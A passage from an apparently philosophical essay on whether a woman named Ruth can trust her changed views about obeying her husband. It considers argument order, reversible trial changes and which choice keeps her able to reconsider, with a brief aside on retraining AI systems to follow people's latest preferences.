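Ruth could also consider the arguments in a different order, since the order in which people consider moral questions can affect their answers. She met the critics of obedience first, so she could reread the arguments starting with its defenders. The counsellor might also know women who read the same books in a different order. If they all reached the same conclusion as Ruth, she would have less reason to worry that hers is an accident of timing. However, she can't forget what she has already read, and even five arguments can be arranged in 120 orders, which is too many to try. Reordering the arguments also wouldn't reveal a bias in how someone selected them. If different orders led to different conclusions, she would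 learn that her view depended on the order, but not which order to trust.

Finally, Ruth could keep the change reversible, in the spirit of Ammann's criterion. She might accept the promotion for a trial period, stay in touch with her parents and put off any decision about leaving her husband. But even when a change is easy to reverse, the person may end up never wanting to reverse it. After a year as a manager, Ruth may find the idea of obeying absurd. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about retraining an AI system on a person's latest preferences, because someone whose values are locked in may ask to stay as they are.

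Refusing the promotion may be no easier to undo, since the pharmacy will give the job to someone else. The counsellor could therefore ask which choice leaves Ruth better able to reconsider. With savings and friends of her own, she could go back to obeying her husband if she came to think it right, but without either she may be unable to stop obeying him. This is a good argument for accepting the promotion. Her husband can still object that it assumes the ability to reconsider matters more than keeping a vow to obey, which is part of what he and Ruth disagree about.
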